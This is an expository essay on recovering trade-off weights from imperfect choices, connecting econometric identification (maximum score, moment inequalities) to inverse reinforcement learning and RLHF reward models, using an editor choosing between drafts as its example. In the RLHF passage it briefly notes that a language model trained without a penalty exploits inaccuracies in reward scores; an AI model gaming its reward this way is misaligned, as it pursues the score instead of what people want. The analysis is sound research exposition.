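# Recovering a principal's trade-off weights from decisions that are only better than random, and what this implies for learning rewards from human choices

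## Weights, choices and the question of identification

Preference inference uses people's decisions to work out what they want. Economists use it to predict how people would respond to untried policies. AI developers use it to turn human judgments about good and bad answers into a training signal. In a common version of the problem, an observer wants to learn the trade-offs of a principal, a person or body that cares about several outcomes. The principal gives each outcome a weight but has never put those weights into numbers. The observer sees only the principal's decisions, some of which are mistakes.

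Econometricians study this problem as dynamic discrete choice, and machine learning researchers study it as inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields, which began independently and arrived at very similar mathematics. In both, many different sets of preferences can account for the same pattern of behaviour, so researchers add assumptions to choose among them. A very common one is an exact formula for how often people choose wrongly. A much weaker assumption would be that people pick the better option more often than chance.

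### An editor and two drafts

Suppose an editor receives two draft answers to a reader's question, A and B, and has to publish one of them. The drafts differ in accuracy and in clarity, and both qualities have a numerical score. Write x for the list of differences, A's scores minus B's, so that x = (1, −1) describes a pair in which A is one point more accurate and one point less clear. Write w for the outcome weights, the numbers that state how much one point of each outcome counts. The editor's true weights are 2 for accuracy and 1 for clarity, though the observer does not know this. Multiplying each difference by its weight and adding up gives the difference in value between the drafts:

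w·x = 2 × (difference in accuracy) + 1 × (difference in clarity)

Draft A is better when this sum is positive. For x = (1, −1), the sum is 2 − 1 = 1, so A is better. The observed choice, d, equals 1 if the editor picks A and 0 if the editor picks B.

Recovering the weights w means working backwards from a record of x and d. The easiest case is an editor who never errs. If that editor picks A when x = (1, −1), then w·x must be positive, so a point of accuracy outweighs a point of clarity. If the editor picks B when x = (1, −3), three points of clarity must outweigh one point of accuracy. Together, these choices put the ratio of the accuracy weight to the clarity weight between 1 and 3. A pick of A at x = (2, −3) raises the lower limit to 1.5, and a pick of B at x = (2, −5) lowers the upper limit to 2.5. Further well-chosen pairs would narrow the range around 2.

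Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) describe the same process geometrically in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. Each comparison cuts the space of possible weights in half, and the observer keeps the half in which the chosen option scores higher. Economists have reasoned from such inequalities for much longer. Molinari (2020) traces the practice to Paul Samuelson's 1938 work in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* and notes that it involves no random error.

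No number of such choices can reveal the overall size of the weights. An editor with weights of 4 and 2 would make the same choice on every pair as one with weights of 0.2 and 0.1, because multiplying both weights by the same positive number never changes the sign of w·x. A perfect chooser's decisions therefore reveal only the direction of the weights, or the ratios between them. This is enough for many purposes. For example, anyone who knows that a point of accuracy counts twice as much as a point of clarity can find the better draft in any pair.

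### What unlimited data could settle

More choices helped in the sequence above because each new pair tested a new rate of exchange between accuracy and clarity. But if the editor only ever meets the pairs x = (1, −1) and x = (1, −3), the ratio could still be anything between 1 and 3 after a million decisions, since every ratio in that range would lead a perfect editor to the same picks.

Econometricians call these problems estimation and identification. Estimation concerns what can be learned from a finite sample. Identification concerns whether unlimited data of a given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would leave only one possible value. The economist Tjalling Koopmans drew the distinction in 1949. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recounts how Koopmans imagined that the observer already knows the full probability distribution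 of the observations, then asked what remains unknown. In the editor's case, the observer would know exactly how often A wins at every x that ever comes up. *A general theory of identification* (2020) says more briefly that identification concerns what there is to learn from data, while statistical inference concerns how to learn it.

Even with unlimited data, several weight vectors may remain possible, and the identified set contains all of them. Molinari calls its members observationally equivalent because each could generate the same distribution of observations under the maintained assumptions. For the two-pair editor, the set contains every pair of positive weights whose ratio lies between 1 and 3.

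A set of this kind is still useful because it settles any comparison in which A gains a point of accuracy and loses less than a point of clarity. According to Manski, though, researchers for most of the twentieth century treated identification as all or nothing, and adopted whatever assumptions would give a single answer. His standard example is missing survey data. A larger survey includes more people who decline to answer as well as more who respond, so the population average stays uncertain unless the analyst assumes something about those who didn't answer. Many analysts assume that whether people answer is unrelated to what their answer would have been. This gives a single estimate, but there is rarely good reason to believe it outside an ideal randomised experiment.

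### Assumptions about error

Real editors make mistakes, so the same pair may lead to A on one day and B on another. The usual way to represent this is a link function, a curve F that turns a difference in value into a probability of choosing A:

P(d = 1 given x) = F(w·x)

In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) interprets choices as the result of adding random noise to each option's value. The person picks the option with the higher resulting value, and the distribution of the noise determines the shape of the curve relating differences in value to choice probabilities.

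The most common choice of curve in AI is the Bradley–Terry model, named after a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. In this model, F is the logistic curve, F(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). At x = (1, −1), the difference in value to the editor is 1, so the editor picks the better draft with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)) = 0.731, or about 73 times in 100.

Boltzmann rationality assumes that people choosing among any number of options pick each one with probability proportional to e^(β × value), where β, the rationality parameter, governs how reliable they are. At β = 0 the choice is completely random, and as β goes to infinity it becomes perfect (*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, 2024). With two options the formula reduces to the logistic curve applied to β times w·x, so Bradley–Terry is the case β = 1. Only the product of β and w matters, so an editor with weights (2, 1) and β = 1 behaves exactly like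 one with weights (1, 0.5) and β = 2, and the analyst has to fix either β or the scale of w by convention. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) calls Boltzmann rationality the standard model of human decision-making and notes that the usual methods use a single fixed β for the overall noisiness of the feedback.

Two derivations support the formula. Jeon and colleagues derive it as the maximum-entropy description, roughly the one that assumes least, of a person whose choices fall short of the best by a given amount on average. Rawat and Rust derive it from random shocks to value that follow a particular bell-like distribution, and they acknowledge that this restriction saves a great deal of computation. These derivations make the formula a reasonable default, but they are not evidence that people's errors follow it, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points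 to other models of noisy choice that are just as plausible.

Under Bradley–Terry, the two-pair editor chooses A 73.1% of the time at x = (1, −1), where w·x is 1, and 26.9% of the time at x = (1, −3), where w·x is −1. On the logistic curve the logarithm of the odds equals w·x, so an observer who knows these frequencies can write two equations, w₁ − w₂ = 1 and w₁ − 3w₂ = −1, whose only solution is w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. A perfect editor's choices on the same pairs showed only that the ratio of the weights was between 1 and 3, whereas these frequencies determine both weights exactly, including their size. The mistakes are informative because the observer claims to know precisely how the error rate falls as the gap in value widens.

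That claim may be false. A steadier colleague could have weights of 1.2 for accuracy and 1 for clarity, and pick the better draft 73.1% of the time no matter how much better it is.

| Pair x | Bradley–Terry editor, weights (2, 1): w·x | Chance of picking A | Steady editor, weights (1.2, 1): w·x | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 1 | 73.1% | 0.2 | 73.1% |
| (1, −3) | −1 | 26.9% | −1.8 | 26.9% |

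No record of choices, however long, can distinguish these two people. An observer who fits the Bradley–Terry model to the steady editor's decisions will estimate weights of 2 and 1, and the model will fit perfectly. The error appears on a new pair such as x = (1, −1.5), where the estimated weights favour A by 0.5 but the steady editor's own weights favour B by 0.3.

The steady editor is invented, but statisticians who study medical decisions have used a similar model. *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes* (Luckett, Laber and Kosorok, 2017) lets a clinician's chance of finding the best treatment depend on the patient's characteristics, and not directly on how much better that treatment is. *Adaptive Weight Learning for Multiple Outcome Optimization with Continuous Treatment* (Wang and Wang, 2024) uses the exponential formula for the same kind of problem. It describes its premise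 as decisions being "at least better than random assignment", but its estimator relies on the formula's entire curve.

Researchers have raised similar doubts in reward learning. Kallus warns that a wrong link function can bias the inferred rewards, and *Sign-SZPO* (2025) warns that the resulting loss of performance may be too large to neglect. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) describes Bradley–Terry as assuming that preferences contain one particular type of structured noise. Its alternative, a method for noiseless preferences, returns to the inequalities of the perfect chooser, which real annotators will eventually violate.

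### Where the choices come from

The simplest data are one-off decisions. Clinicians who treat bipolar disorder, for example, must weigh depression against mania, because antidepressants can relieve depressive episodes but may also bring on manic ones. Luckett and colleagues estimate the weight between two such outcomes from treatment records, assuming that clinicians try, imperfectly, to do what is best for each patient. Here the patient is the principal, and the clinician chooses on the patient's behalf. Unlike in the editor example, the observer must first estimate x, the difference between the outcomes that two treatments would have produced.

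A demonstration is a record of behaviour over time, in which each action changes the options that come next. For example, an editor revising a draft might check a source before rewriting the paragraph that depends on it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from such records. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The model had 360 million parameters, and recommendations based on it improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as a choice from all the courses of action open to the person. The observer never sees these options and may be wrong about what they were.

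Pairwise comparisons come from annotators, people who look at two outputs of an AI system and mark the one they prefer. Comparisons are used because, as Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, nobody can give a paragraph a meaningful numerical score, but most people can judge which of two responses is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from the PRISM dataset. Asked who the South African president was, one model replied with just the name Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking recent sources. The annotator preferred the second reply. The replies differ in accuracy, length and caution, and the annotator's single mark, the only record of the choice, doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

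Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the predominant method for fitting language models to human preferences, uses such marks as its data. Liu and colleagues describe the usual sequence. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers. They then collect comparisons and train a reward model, a function that scores outputs as a substitute for human judgment. Training finds the parameters that make the recorded preferences most probable under Bradley–Terry. If the score is a weighted sum of features, this step is a logistic regression on feature differences, the same problem as the editor's but with thousands of machine-generated features in place of accuracy and clarity. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model until its answers score highly, subject to a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version. Rawat notes that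 without the penalty, the model exploits inaccuracies in the scores.

Errors in the weights carry over into this last step. If the reward model had learned equal weights for accuracy and clarity, training would favour answers that give up one point of accuracy for 1.5 points of clarity, a trade that the editor with weights 2 and 1 would reject. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, which a weighted sum does if its weights have the right direction. The overall size of the weights still affects optimisation, because doubling every weight is equivalent to halving the penalty. Developers can correct for size by adjusting the penalty, but that does not fix a wrong ratio.

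Under Manski's Law of Decreasing Credibility, conclusions become less believable the more an analyst assumes. The logistic curve is a much stronger assumption than "better than random", which holds for both editors in the table, although it can mean better on every problem or only better on average. An observer who assumes only this can still tell which draft is better in each of the two pairs, but again knows only that the ratio of the weights lies between 1 and 3. Since the 1970s, econometricians have studied what richer data could add. Kallus applies some of their ideas to RLHF, but aims to find good policies rather than recover the weights, and nobody seems to have compared the two fields' conditions one by one. How much of the principal's weights can an observer still recover by assuming only that choices are better than random?

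## What "better than random" can mean

An observer cannot infer what the editor wants from a record of choices, however long, without assuming something about how good those choices are. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show why in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function, which holds what the person wants, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's skill, bias and carelessness. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both parts from it.

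In the editor's case, the weights play the role of the reward function. Suppose one editor has weights (2, 1) and always picks the better draft by those weights. A second editor has weights (−2, −1), so that errors and muddle count as good, but always picks the worse draft by those weights. At x = (1, −1), draft A is worth 1 more than B to the first editor and 1 less to the second, so both pick A. They agree on every other pair too, because reversing the weights and reversing the planner cancel out.

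The perverse editor is only one of many alternatives. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Their short proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the behaviour regardless. For example, an editor with weights (1, 5) could have made the same choices by following a house rule without caring about its results. The theorem assumes the observer already knows the behaviour perfectly, so behaviour alone cannot identify the reward function. Watching a person in more varied situations removes some other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning, but this one can remain however varied the situations are.

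An AI system that acts without knowing the reward function can do a lot of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever such a system does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the largest that any policy could have.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

When two theories fit the same facts, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The good editor and the perverse editor are almost equally simple by this measure, because adding two minus signs to a program for one turns it into a program for the other.

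Some absurd explanations are even simpler. In one, the person has no preferences and the planner simply outputs the observed behaviour. In another, the person's only preference is to do whatever they did, and the planner satisfies it perfectly. Given code that produces the behaviour, a programmer could build either explanation with a few extra lines, so both are close to the shortest possible. These results hold for what the paper calls reasonable programming languages, in which operations such as negation are short. Someone could contrive a language in which the true explanation has the shortest code, but they would already need to know that explanation.

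The paper also conjectures that any explanation people would find sensible is much longer than these, because it would have to contain exact information about human bias. In experiments on anchoring, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to include why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is weaker, because human behaviour is itself complicated, and if people really do have goals and flawed ways of pursuing them, the shortest program for their behaviour may contain both. But the perverse editor would remain even if the conjecture were false, because two minus signs would still add very little to the length of an explanation.

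This ambiguity about sign matters because preference inference separates the weights from the person and gives them to a more capable optimiser. A system that competently pursued (−2, −1) would publish the worst draft every time. The ambiguity would be harmless to someone who only wanted to predict the editor's next choice, just as a physicist could swap the labels "positive" and "negative" on every electric charge and predict the same experiments.

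### Breaking the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer must add "normative assumptions" about what people want or how well they pursue it, which observation alone cannot supply. "Better than random" is an assumption of this kind. If an editor picks the better draft 73.1% of the time under weights (2, 1), the same choices are right only 26.9% of the time under weights (−2, −1). Requiring more than 50% rules out the negative weights.

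We cannot tell from the choices whether this requirement holds, because even a perfectly consistent record fits mostly right choices and mostly wrong ones equally well. At most, we can find that the choices are inconsistent. For example, if the editor usually picks A at x = (1, −1) and also usually picks A at x = (−1, 1), no weights make both majority choices right.

Economists have met the same difficulty. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) argue that choices alone cannot reveal what is good for a person, even with unlimited data and a perfectly rational chooser. For example, someone who always shares when given the chance may enjoy sharing, or may share only out of guilt and be happier if the chance never came up.

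One response is to add mild assumptions and infer the mistakes and the preferences together. In one example, a woman sees a coin land heads three times. She then turns down a bet that pays $120 for heads and $90 for tails, and takes one that pays $85 for heads and $120 for tails. Before the flips, she would have chosen the first bet. If how much she values money doesn't depend on how the coin lands, she must believe that tails is "due", which is the gambler's fallacy.

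The observer can then use this mistake to interpret less obvious choices. After three heads, she also prefers getting four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to getting five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. Since she thinks tails is more likely, she must like oranges more than apples. The longer *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) argues that behaviour can reveal preferences that it fails to implement.

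For the editor, a similarly mild assumption is that accuracy and clarity are both good. This rules out the perverse editor, whose weights are negative, but not the editor with weights (1, 5) who follows a house rule, so it does not determine the ratio of the weights.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, accept the impossibility result and get round it with additional data. They collect behaviour on tasks where the reward is known, then train a model to map behaviour directly to rewards. The method came close to the highest possible score on an earlier benchmark of flawed behaviour. An observer could do something similar by asking the editor to choose drafts for a client with published weights. This would expose a perverse editor, provided the editor works the same way when the weights are unknown. Schwarzer and colleagues' method likewise requires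 that the kind of behaviour not change between training and use.

One could also examine how the person makes the choices. *Beyond algorithmic equivalence* considers whether a person's code, box diagram or brain scan could reveal more about reward than inputs and outputs do. Even with such a scan, somebody would have to decide which parts of the mechanism count as goals and which as errors.

### Three readings

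"Better than random" is the least demanding of these remedies, but it has at least three meanings, and what an observer can conclude depends greatly on which one is meant.

The strictest meaning is that the editor does better than random on every problem. The editor picks A with probability above one half whenever w·x is positive, and below one half whenever it is negative. Econometricians call this the median condition. It allows the error rate to vary from pair to pair in any way, as long as it stays below one half. Both the Bradley–Terry editor and the steady editor satisfy the condition. With enough variety among the pairs, it can determine the direction of the weights completely.

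Reward learning has a related condition. Suppose an analyst assumes Boltzmann rationality, but the person's behaviour follows some other pattern. Schwarzer and colleagues report a 2022 result by Skalse and Abate that the analyst still finds the right optimal policies only if the person takes the best actions most often. With two options, this is the median condition.

A looser reading requires only that the choices agree with w on more than half of all problems. The editor may then be reliably wrong about some pairs if right about enough others. The remaining reading requires the editor's choices to be worth more, on average, than choices made by flipping a coin. Both readings are versions of "better than random on average".

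An editor who is better than random on every problem meets both of the looser standards for any mixture of pairs, but neither of those standards implies the other. Suppose an editor is right about nine pairs in which the drafts differ in value by 1, and wrong about a tenth in which they differ by 20. The editor's choices agree with the weights 90% of the time but do worse than a coin flip, because the total gain of 9 is smaller than the loss of 20. An editor who got only the tenth pair right would do better than a coin flip despite being wrong 90% of the time.

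### What the average gain reveals

The value reading leads to a simple inequality. On a given pair, a coin is worth the average of the two drafts. Picking A gains half of w·x over that average, and picking B loses the same amount. The factor 2d − 1 is +1 for a pick of A and −1 for a pick of B, so the gain over the coin is

½ (2d − 1)(w·x)

For the choices to beat the coin, the average of this quantity over all problems must be positive. The factor ½ does not affect the sign, and w is the same for every problem, so it can move outside the average:

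w·E[(2d − 1)x] > 0

E stands for the average over all problems. The vector (2d − 1)x is the chosen draft's scores minus the rejected draft's scores, so its average, m, describes how chosen drafts typically differ from rejected ones. An observer with unlimited data knows m exactly. The inequality then requires only that w lie within 90 degrees of m. This excludes half of all directions, and observing more choices cannot exclude any others. The inequality also rules out the perverse editor, because w and −w cannot both satisfy it.

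The two pairs from the Bradley–Terry example show how little this can be. Suppose x = (1, −1) and x = (1, −3) come up equally often, and the editor picks A 73.1% and 26.9% of the time respectively. The average of 2d − 1 is 0.462 on the first pair and −0.462 on the second. Averaging over both gives

m = ½ [0.462 × (1, −1) − 0.462 × (1, −3)] = (0, 0.462)

This implies only that the clarity weight is positive. The accuracy weight could be any number, including a large negative one. Under the median condition, the same record restricts the ratio of the weights to between 1 and 3.

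Under the agreement reading, the results depend on how common each pair is. If the two pairs are equally common, weights that get only one of the majority choices right agree with exactly half of the record, which is not enough, so the ratio must again lie between 1 and 3. If the first pair makes up 60% of the record, weights that get the first pair right and the second wrong agree with 54.6% of the choices. These weights pass, so the upper limit of 3 disappears.

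### Separate inequalities for separate groups

An observer can recover much of this lost information by splitting the problems into groups and assuming that the editor chooses better than random within each one, so that each group gives its own inequality. In the two-pair record, treating each pair as a group gives w₁ − w₂ > 0 from the first and 3w₂ − w₁ > 0 from the second, which restores the range of 1 to 3 for w₁/w₂. Splitting the problems more finely strengthens the assumption. A single group only requires the editor to do better than random on average, while a separate group for every possible x requires it on every problem, which is the median condition.

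Econometricians call restrictions of this type moment inequalities, a moment being an average over a population. Pakes, Porter and colleagues (2014) set out general conditions for using them in *Moment Inequalities and Their Application*. They assume that people or firms choose whatever they expect to be best given what they know. The chosen option must then be at least as good, on average, as any alternative they could have taken. The analyst may average over any group of cases, or use any non-negative weights, as long as the grouping or weighting uses only information the chooser had. The method needs no formula for the errors, but it often yields an identified set instead of a single answer.

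One application concerns the cost to banks of installing and running cash machines. A bank that installs ten machines presumably expects the tenth to earn more than it costs and an eleventh to earn less. Averaging such comparisons over many banks can bound the cost from above and below.

Pakes and colleagues identify unmeasured reasons for a choice as the main difficulty. Suppose the editor knows that one draft could bring a lawsuit, but the observer's scores leave out legal risk. Legal risk may favour A as often as B over all pairs, but it will tend to favour the draft the editor picks because it influences the choice. Chosen drafts can then look worse than rejected ones on accuracy and clarity even though the editor is choosing well, and the inequality would fail at the true weights.

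The analyst also has to group cases more carefully when the chooser is merely better than random. In Pakes and colleagues' setting, the chooser maximises expected returns, so the analyst may even group cases by the option chosen. With the editor, groups must depend on the drafts and not on the decision. For example, if there are ten pairs, all with a difference in value of 1, B is better in nine of them, and the editor picks the better draft 60% of the time, then on average the editor picks A wrongly 3.6 times and rightly 0.6 times. The editor beats a coin on every pair, but A is usually the worse draft in the pairs where the editor picked it.

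*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) offers a close parallel in reward learning, combining records from several imperfect demonstrators. The analyst declares an upper limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best possible. Each limit becomes a set of linear restrictions on the reward function, and adding demonstrators can only shrink the set of rewards that satisfy them all. Like the grouped inequalities, this approach needs no formula for the errors, but it does need the declared limits to be correct, because one that is too strict can exclude the true reward. The coin-flipping inequality also applies to demonstrations if x is replaced by the average outcomes of whole courses of action.

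The number of separate inequalities matters more than the number of decisions behind each one, because a million decisions pooled into one average give only one inequality. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) treats every ranked pair of demonstrations as a separate inequality that restricts the reward weights. It proves that the remaining ambiguity shrinks exponentially as randomly chosen inequalities are added. However, the proof uses rankings that follow the true reward, so every inequality is known to be correct.

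### An editor who looks only at accuracy

Suppose the editor still wants both accuracy and clarity, with weights (2, 1), but never notices clarity and always picks the more accurate draft. A perfect editor with weights (1, 0) would make exactly the same choices. The angle θ between (1, 0) and (2, 1) satisfies cos θ = 2/√5, so θ is about 26.6 degrees.

How often this editor is right depends on which pairs come up. The simplest case is a spread of x that is even in all directions. Each weight vector has a dividing line at right angles to it, with A better on one side and B better on the other. The lines for (1, 0) and (2, 1) cross at the angle θ, and the two vectors disagree only in the pair of opposite wedges between the lines. Those wedges cover 2θ of the full circle of 2π radians, so

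agreement = 1 − θ/π = 1 − 26.6/180 = 0.85

*Self-Directed Linear Classification* (2023) uses rotational symmetry to derive the same disagreement rate, θ/π, in any number of dimensions. The editor chooses correctly in 85% of pairs. These choices also achieve 2/√5, or 89%, of a perfect editor's gain over choosing at random.

In the other 15% of pairs, the more accurate draft is less clear by more than two points for every point of accuracy it gains. At x = (1, −3), for example, B is better by 1, yet this editor picks A every time. At x = (1, −1), or whenever one draft is better on both counts, the editor is always right. More data do not average these errors out because they are systematic, going the same way each time a given kind of pair comes up. An annotator who overlooks one quality of an answer would produce the same pattern of errors.

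The 85% figure assumes an even spread. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) notes that a stretched, elliptical distribution becomes even after a change of scale, so other cases are easy to work out. Agreement changes with the spread even when the editor's habit and weights stay the same. If differences in clarity are typically twice as large as differences in accuracy, rescaling turns the true weights into (2, 2), the angle rises to 45 degrees, and agreement falls to 75%. If differences in accuracy are twice as large, agreement rises to 92%.

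With the even spread, an observer who assumes that the editor is better than random on every problem will conclude that the weights point in the direction (1, 0). This conclusion is wrong, even though it fits the editor's choices perfectly. An observer who assumes only that the editor is better than random on average also finds that m points along (1, 0), but learns only that the accuracy weight is positive. That is consistent with the true weights, but also with (1, 100) and (1, −100). Groups of intermediate size lead to the results below.

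| How the observer groups the pairs | What the inequalities require | Range of directions left | Are the true weights (2, 1) included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs together | w₁ > 0 | 180° | Yes |
| Two groups: one draft is better on both qualities, or each is better on one | w₁ > w₂ and w₁ > −w₂ | 90° | Yes |
| As above, with the second group split by whether the clarity gap exceeds the accuracy gap | w₁ > 2.41w₂ and w₁ > −w₂ | 67.5° | No |
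| Every pair separately | w₁ > 0 and w₂ = 0 | A single direction | No |

Splitting the pairs into two groups helps because the editor does better than chance in both. The next split isolates the pairs in which one draft is more accurate, the other is clearer, and clarity differs more than accuracy. The editor is wrong on 59% of these pairs, so the better-than-random assumption is false for that group and the inequality excludes the true weights. The observer can't detect this from the record, because (1, 0) satisfies every inequality however finely the pairs are divided. To choose groups safely, the observer needs information from outside the choices about where the editor goes wrong.

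## When the choices determine the weights

The editor who looks only at accuracy misleads an observer who applies the median condition to every pair, because that editor is reliably wrong on 15% of them. If the condition is true of every pair and the pairs vary enough, the choices determine the ratio of the weights exactly, and the observer needs no formula for the errors. Manski introduced this approach in *Maximum score estimation of the stochastic utility model of choice* (1975) and, in *Semiparametric analysis of discrete response* (1985), worked out when it succeeds.

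### Where the choices switch

Suppose accuracy can differ by any amount, while clarity differs only in whole points. When A is one point less clear than B and no more accurate, B is better and the editor usually picks it. If the clarity gap stays the same and A's lead in accuracy grows, the editor eventually picks A more than half the time. For weights (2, 1), this happens at a lead of 0.5, where w·x = 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0. An observer who finds that point knows that half a point of accuracy makes up for a whole point of clarity, so the ratio of the weights is 2.

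The shape of the curve on either side of the crossing doesn't matter. The Bradley–Terry editor with weights (2, 1) moves smoothly from picking B to picking A, while the steady editor with weights (1.2, 1) jumps from picking A 26.9% of the time to picking it 73.1% of the time. When these editors saw only the pairs (1, −1) and (1, −3), we couldn't tell them apart from any record of their choices. Here it is easy, because the first switches at a lead of 0.5 and the second at 0.83.

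Manski's theorem covers any number of outcomes. It assumes that:

- the editor picks A with probability above one half when w·x is positive, below one half when it is negative, and exactly one half when it is zero;
- no outcome difference is a fixed combination of the others;
- at least one outcome with a non-zero weight varies continuously, and its difference has some chance of falling in any given interval, whatever the other differences are.

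Unlimited choices then leave only one possible direction for w.

To prove this, take any candidate weights b that point in a different direction from w. On pairs where b and w disagree about the winner, the editor's majority choices follow w. The observer can therefore reject b if such pairs appear with positive probability.

Let accuracy be the outcome that varies continuously, and let its true weight w₁ be positive. (If it is negative, the same argument works with the signs reversed.) Hold the differences in all the other outcomes fixed. Draft A is then better when its lead in accuracy exceeds the switching point

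s = −(w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …)/w₁

If b₁ is also positive, the candidate weights have their own switching point,

t = −(b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + …)/b₁

and they disagree with the true weights whenever the lead falls between s and t. This has positive probability unless s and t are equal. For example, the candidate weights (1.5, 1) put the switch at 0.67 when A is one point less clear. At a lead of 0.6 they favour B, but the editor usually picks A.

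Could s and t be equal for every combination of the other differences? Setting them equal gives

(w₂/w₁ − b₂/b₁)x₂ + (w₃/w₁ − b₃/b₁)x₃ + … = 0

The brackets cannot all be zero, because b would then be a positive multiple of w. So if the equation held on every pair, one of the differences would be a fixed combination of the others, contrary to the second assumption. Therefore s and t differ on some share of the pairs, and the observer can reject b.

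The remaining candidates have b₁ zero or negative. If b₁ is zero, the candidate's ranking doesn't depend on the size of A's lead in accuracy, but the true ranking changes at s. If b₁ is negative, the candidate ranks B above A when A's lead is very large, although A is better. Both kinds of disagreement have positive probability, so only positive multiples of w remain.

### What each condition contributes

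Suppose the observer adds a third score, polish, which always equals accuracy plus clarity. Weights of (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) then give the same difference in value on every pair, so no choices could distinguish them. Manski (1985) calls this a global failure of identification in *Semiparametric Analysis of Random Effects Linear Models from Binary Panel Data*, which applies the theorem to people who make the same choice in two periods. If the errors followed the logistic formula, ruling out such redundant scores would be enough to determine the weights, which is why the observer who trusted the Bradley–Terry model needed only two pairs. Without the formula, ruling them out limits the weights but does not determine them.

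The continuous outcome prevents what Manski calls a local failure. If leads in accuracy came only in whole points, the editor would favour B at a lead of zero and A at a lead of one, and the switch could happen at any lead in between. One continuous outcome is enough, provided the editor cares about it. If length varied continuously and the editor ignored it, no change in length would change which draft was better.

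Read literally, the condition also requires leads of unlimited size, which no scoring scale allows. The editor's case does not need such leads. Every weight vector's dividing line passes through x = (0, 0), so any two directions disagree on a wedge that starts there. If both qualities vary continuously, even pairs with very small differences fill part of every wedge. This argument fails when the editor also has a fixed leaning towards A, because the dividing line then misses the origin and the observer has to search for it. Even so, *New possibilities in identification of binary choice models with fixed effects* (Zhu, 2022) shows that outcomes with a limited range can identify the weights of people who each have an unknown fixed leaning. The result requires a condition called sign saturation, without which identification fails unless the errors belong to a small class of distributions.

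The requirement that tied options each be chosen with probability exactly one half matters even though exact ties almost never occur when an outcome is continuous, because it fixes the point where the choices switch from favoring one option to favoring the other. Ordinary habits can move that point. Komarova (2026), in *Quantile Restrictions, Revealed Rankings, and the Limits of Multinomial Choice*, examines which kinds of chooser satisfy the requirement. For example, a person who tosses a fair coin on some pairs and judges the others carefully satisfies it, even if the share of coin tosses varies from pair to pair.

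A person who sometimes overlooks one of the options will not choose evenly between two equally good ones, unless they overlook both equally often. Suppose the Bradley–Terry editor reads only draft A on 10% of pairs and publishes it. At a tie, A then wins 55% of the time. When A is one point less clear, its share reaches one half at a lead of only 0.39, which gives an estimated ratio of 2.6. When A is one point clearer, the estimate is 1.6. The observer would notice the problem because the two estimates conflict, and could fix it in two ways. Shuffling which draft comes first makes the neglect even and returns the threshold to one half. Alternatively, the observer can look at very lopsided pairs. If A's share never falls below 10% however bad A is, and B's share has no such floor, the correct threshold is 55%. Komarova notes that extreme pairs can reveal the attention probabilities in this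 way.

### Near-ties carry the information

Any wrong direction b, like the accuracy-only weights, disagrees with w only on pairs between the two dividing lines. The editor's choices on all other pairs cannot help the observer tell b from w, however many the observer collects. Manski and Thompson (1985) state in *Operational Characteristics of Maximum Score Estimation* that the choices separate w from b only if pairs on which the two disagree come up with positive probability.

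When b is close to w, all such pairs are nearly balanced. Suppose A is better by the true weights but not by the candidate's, so that w·x is positive and b·x is zero or negative. For any positive number c, subtracting c times b·x cannot lower the total, so

w·x ≤ w·x − c(b·x) = (w − cb)·x

The right-hand side is at most the length of w − cb times the length of x. If the angle θ between w and b is less than 90 degrees, the best choice of c makes w − cb as short as |w| sin θ, where |w| is the length of w. Therefore

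0 < w·x ≤ |w| |x| sin θ

For weights (2, 1), |w| is 2.24, so when the list of differences between two drafts has length 3, the gap in their value can be as large as 6.7. Only pairs with a gap of at most 0.12 can help the observer reject a direction one degree away from the truth, which could mean a ratio of 2.09 instead of 2.

These are also the pairs on which people tend to be least reliable. At a gap of 0.12, a Bradley–Terry editor picks the better draft only 53% of the time. Unlimited data would still reveal the preference, because any share above one half eventually becomes clear, but a limited record may not. Larger offsetting differences help, because how closely a pair tests the ratio depends on the gap relative to the differences. The pairs (1, −1.9) and (10, −19) both test whether the ratio is above 1.9, but the gap is 0.1 in the first and 1 in the second, so this editor's preference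 is much easier to see in the second.

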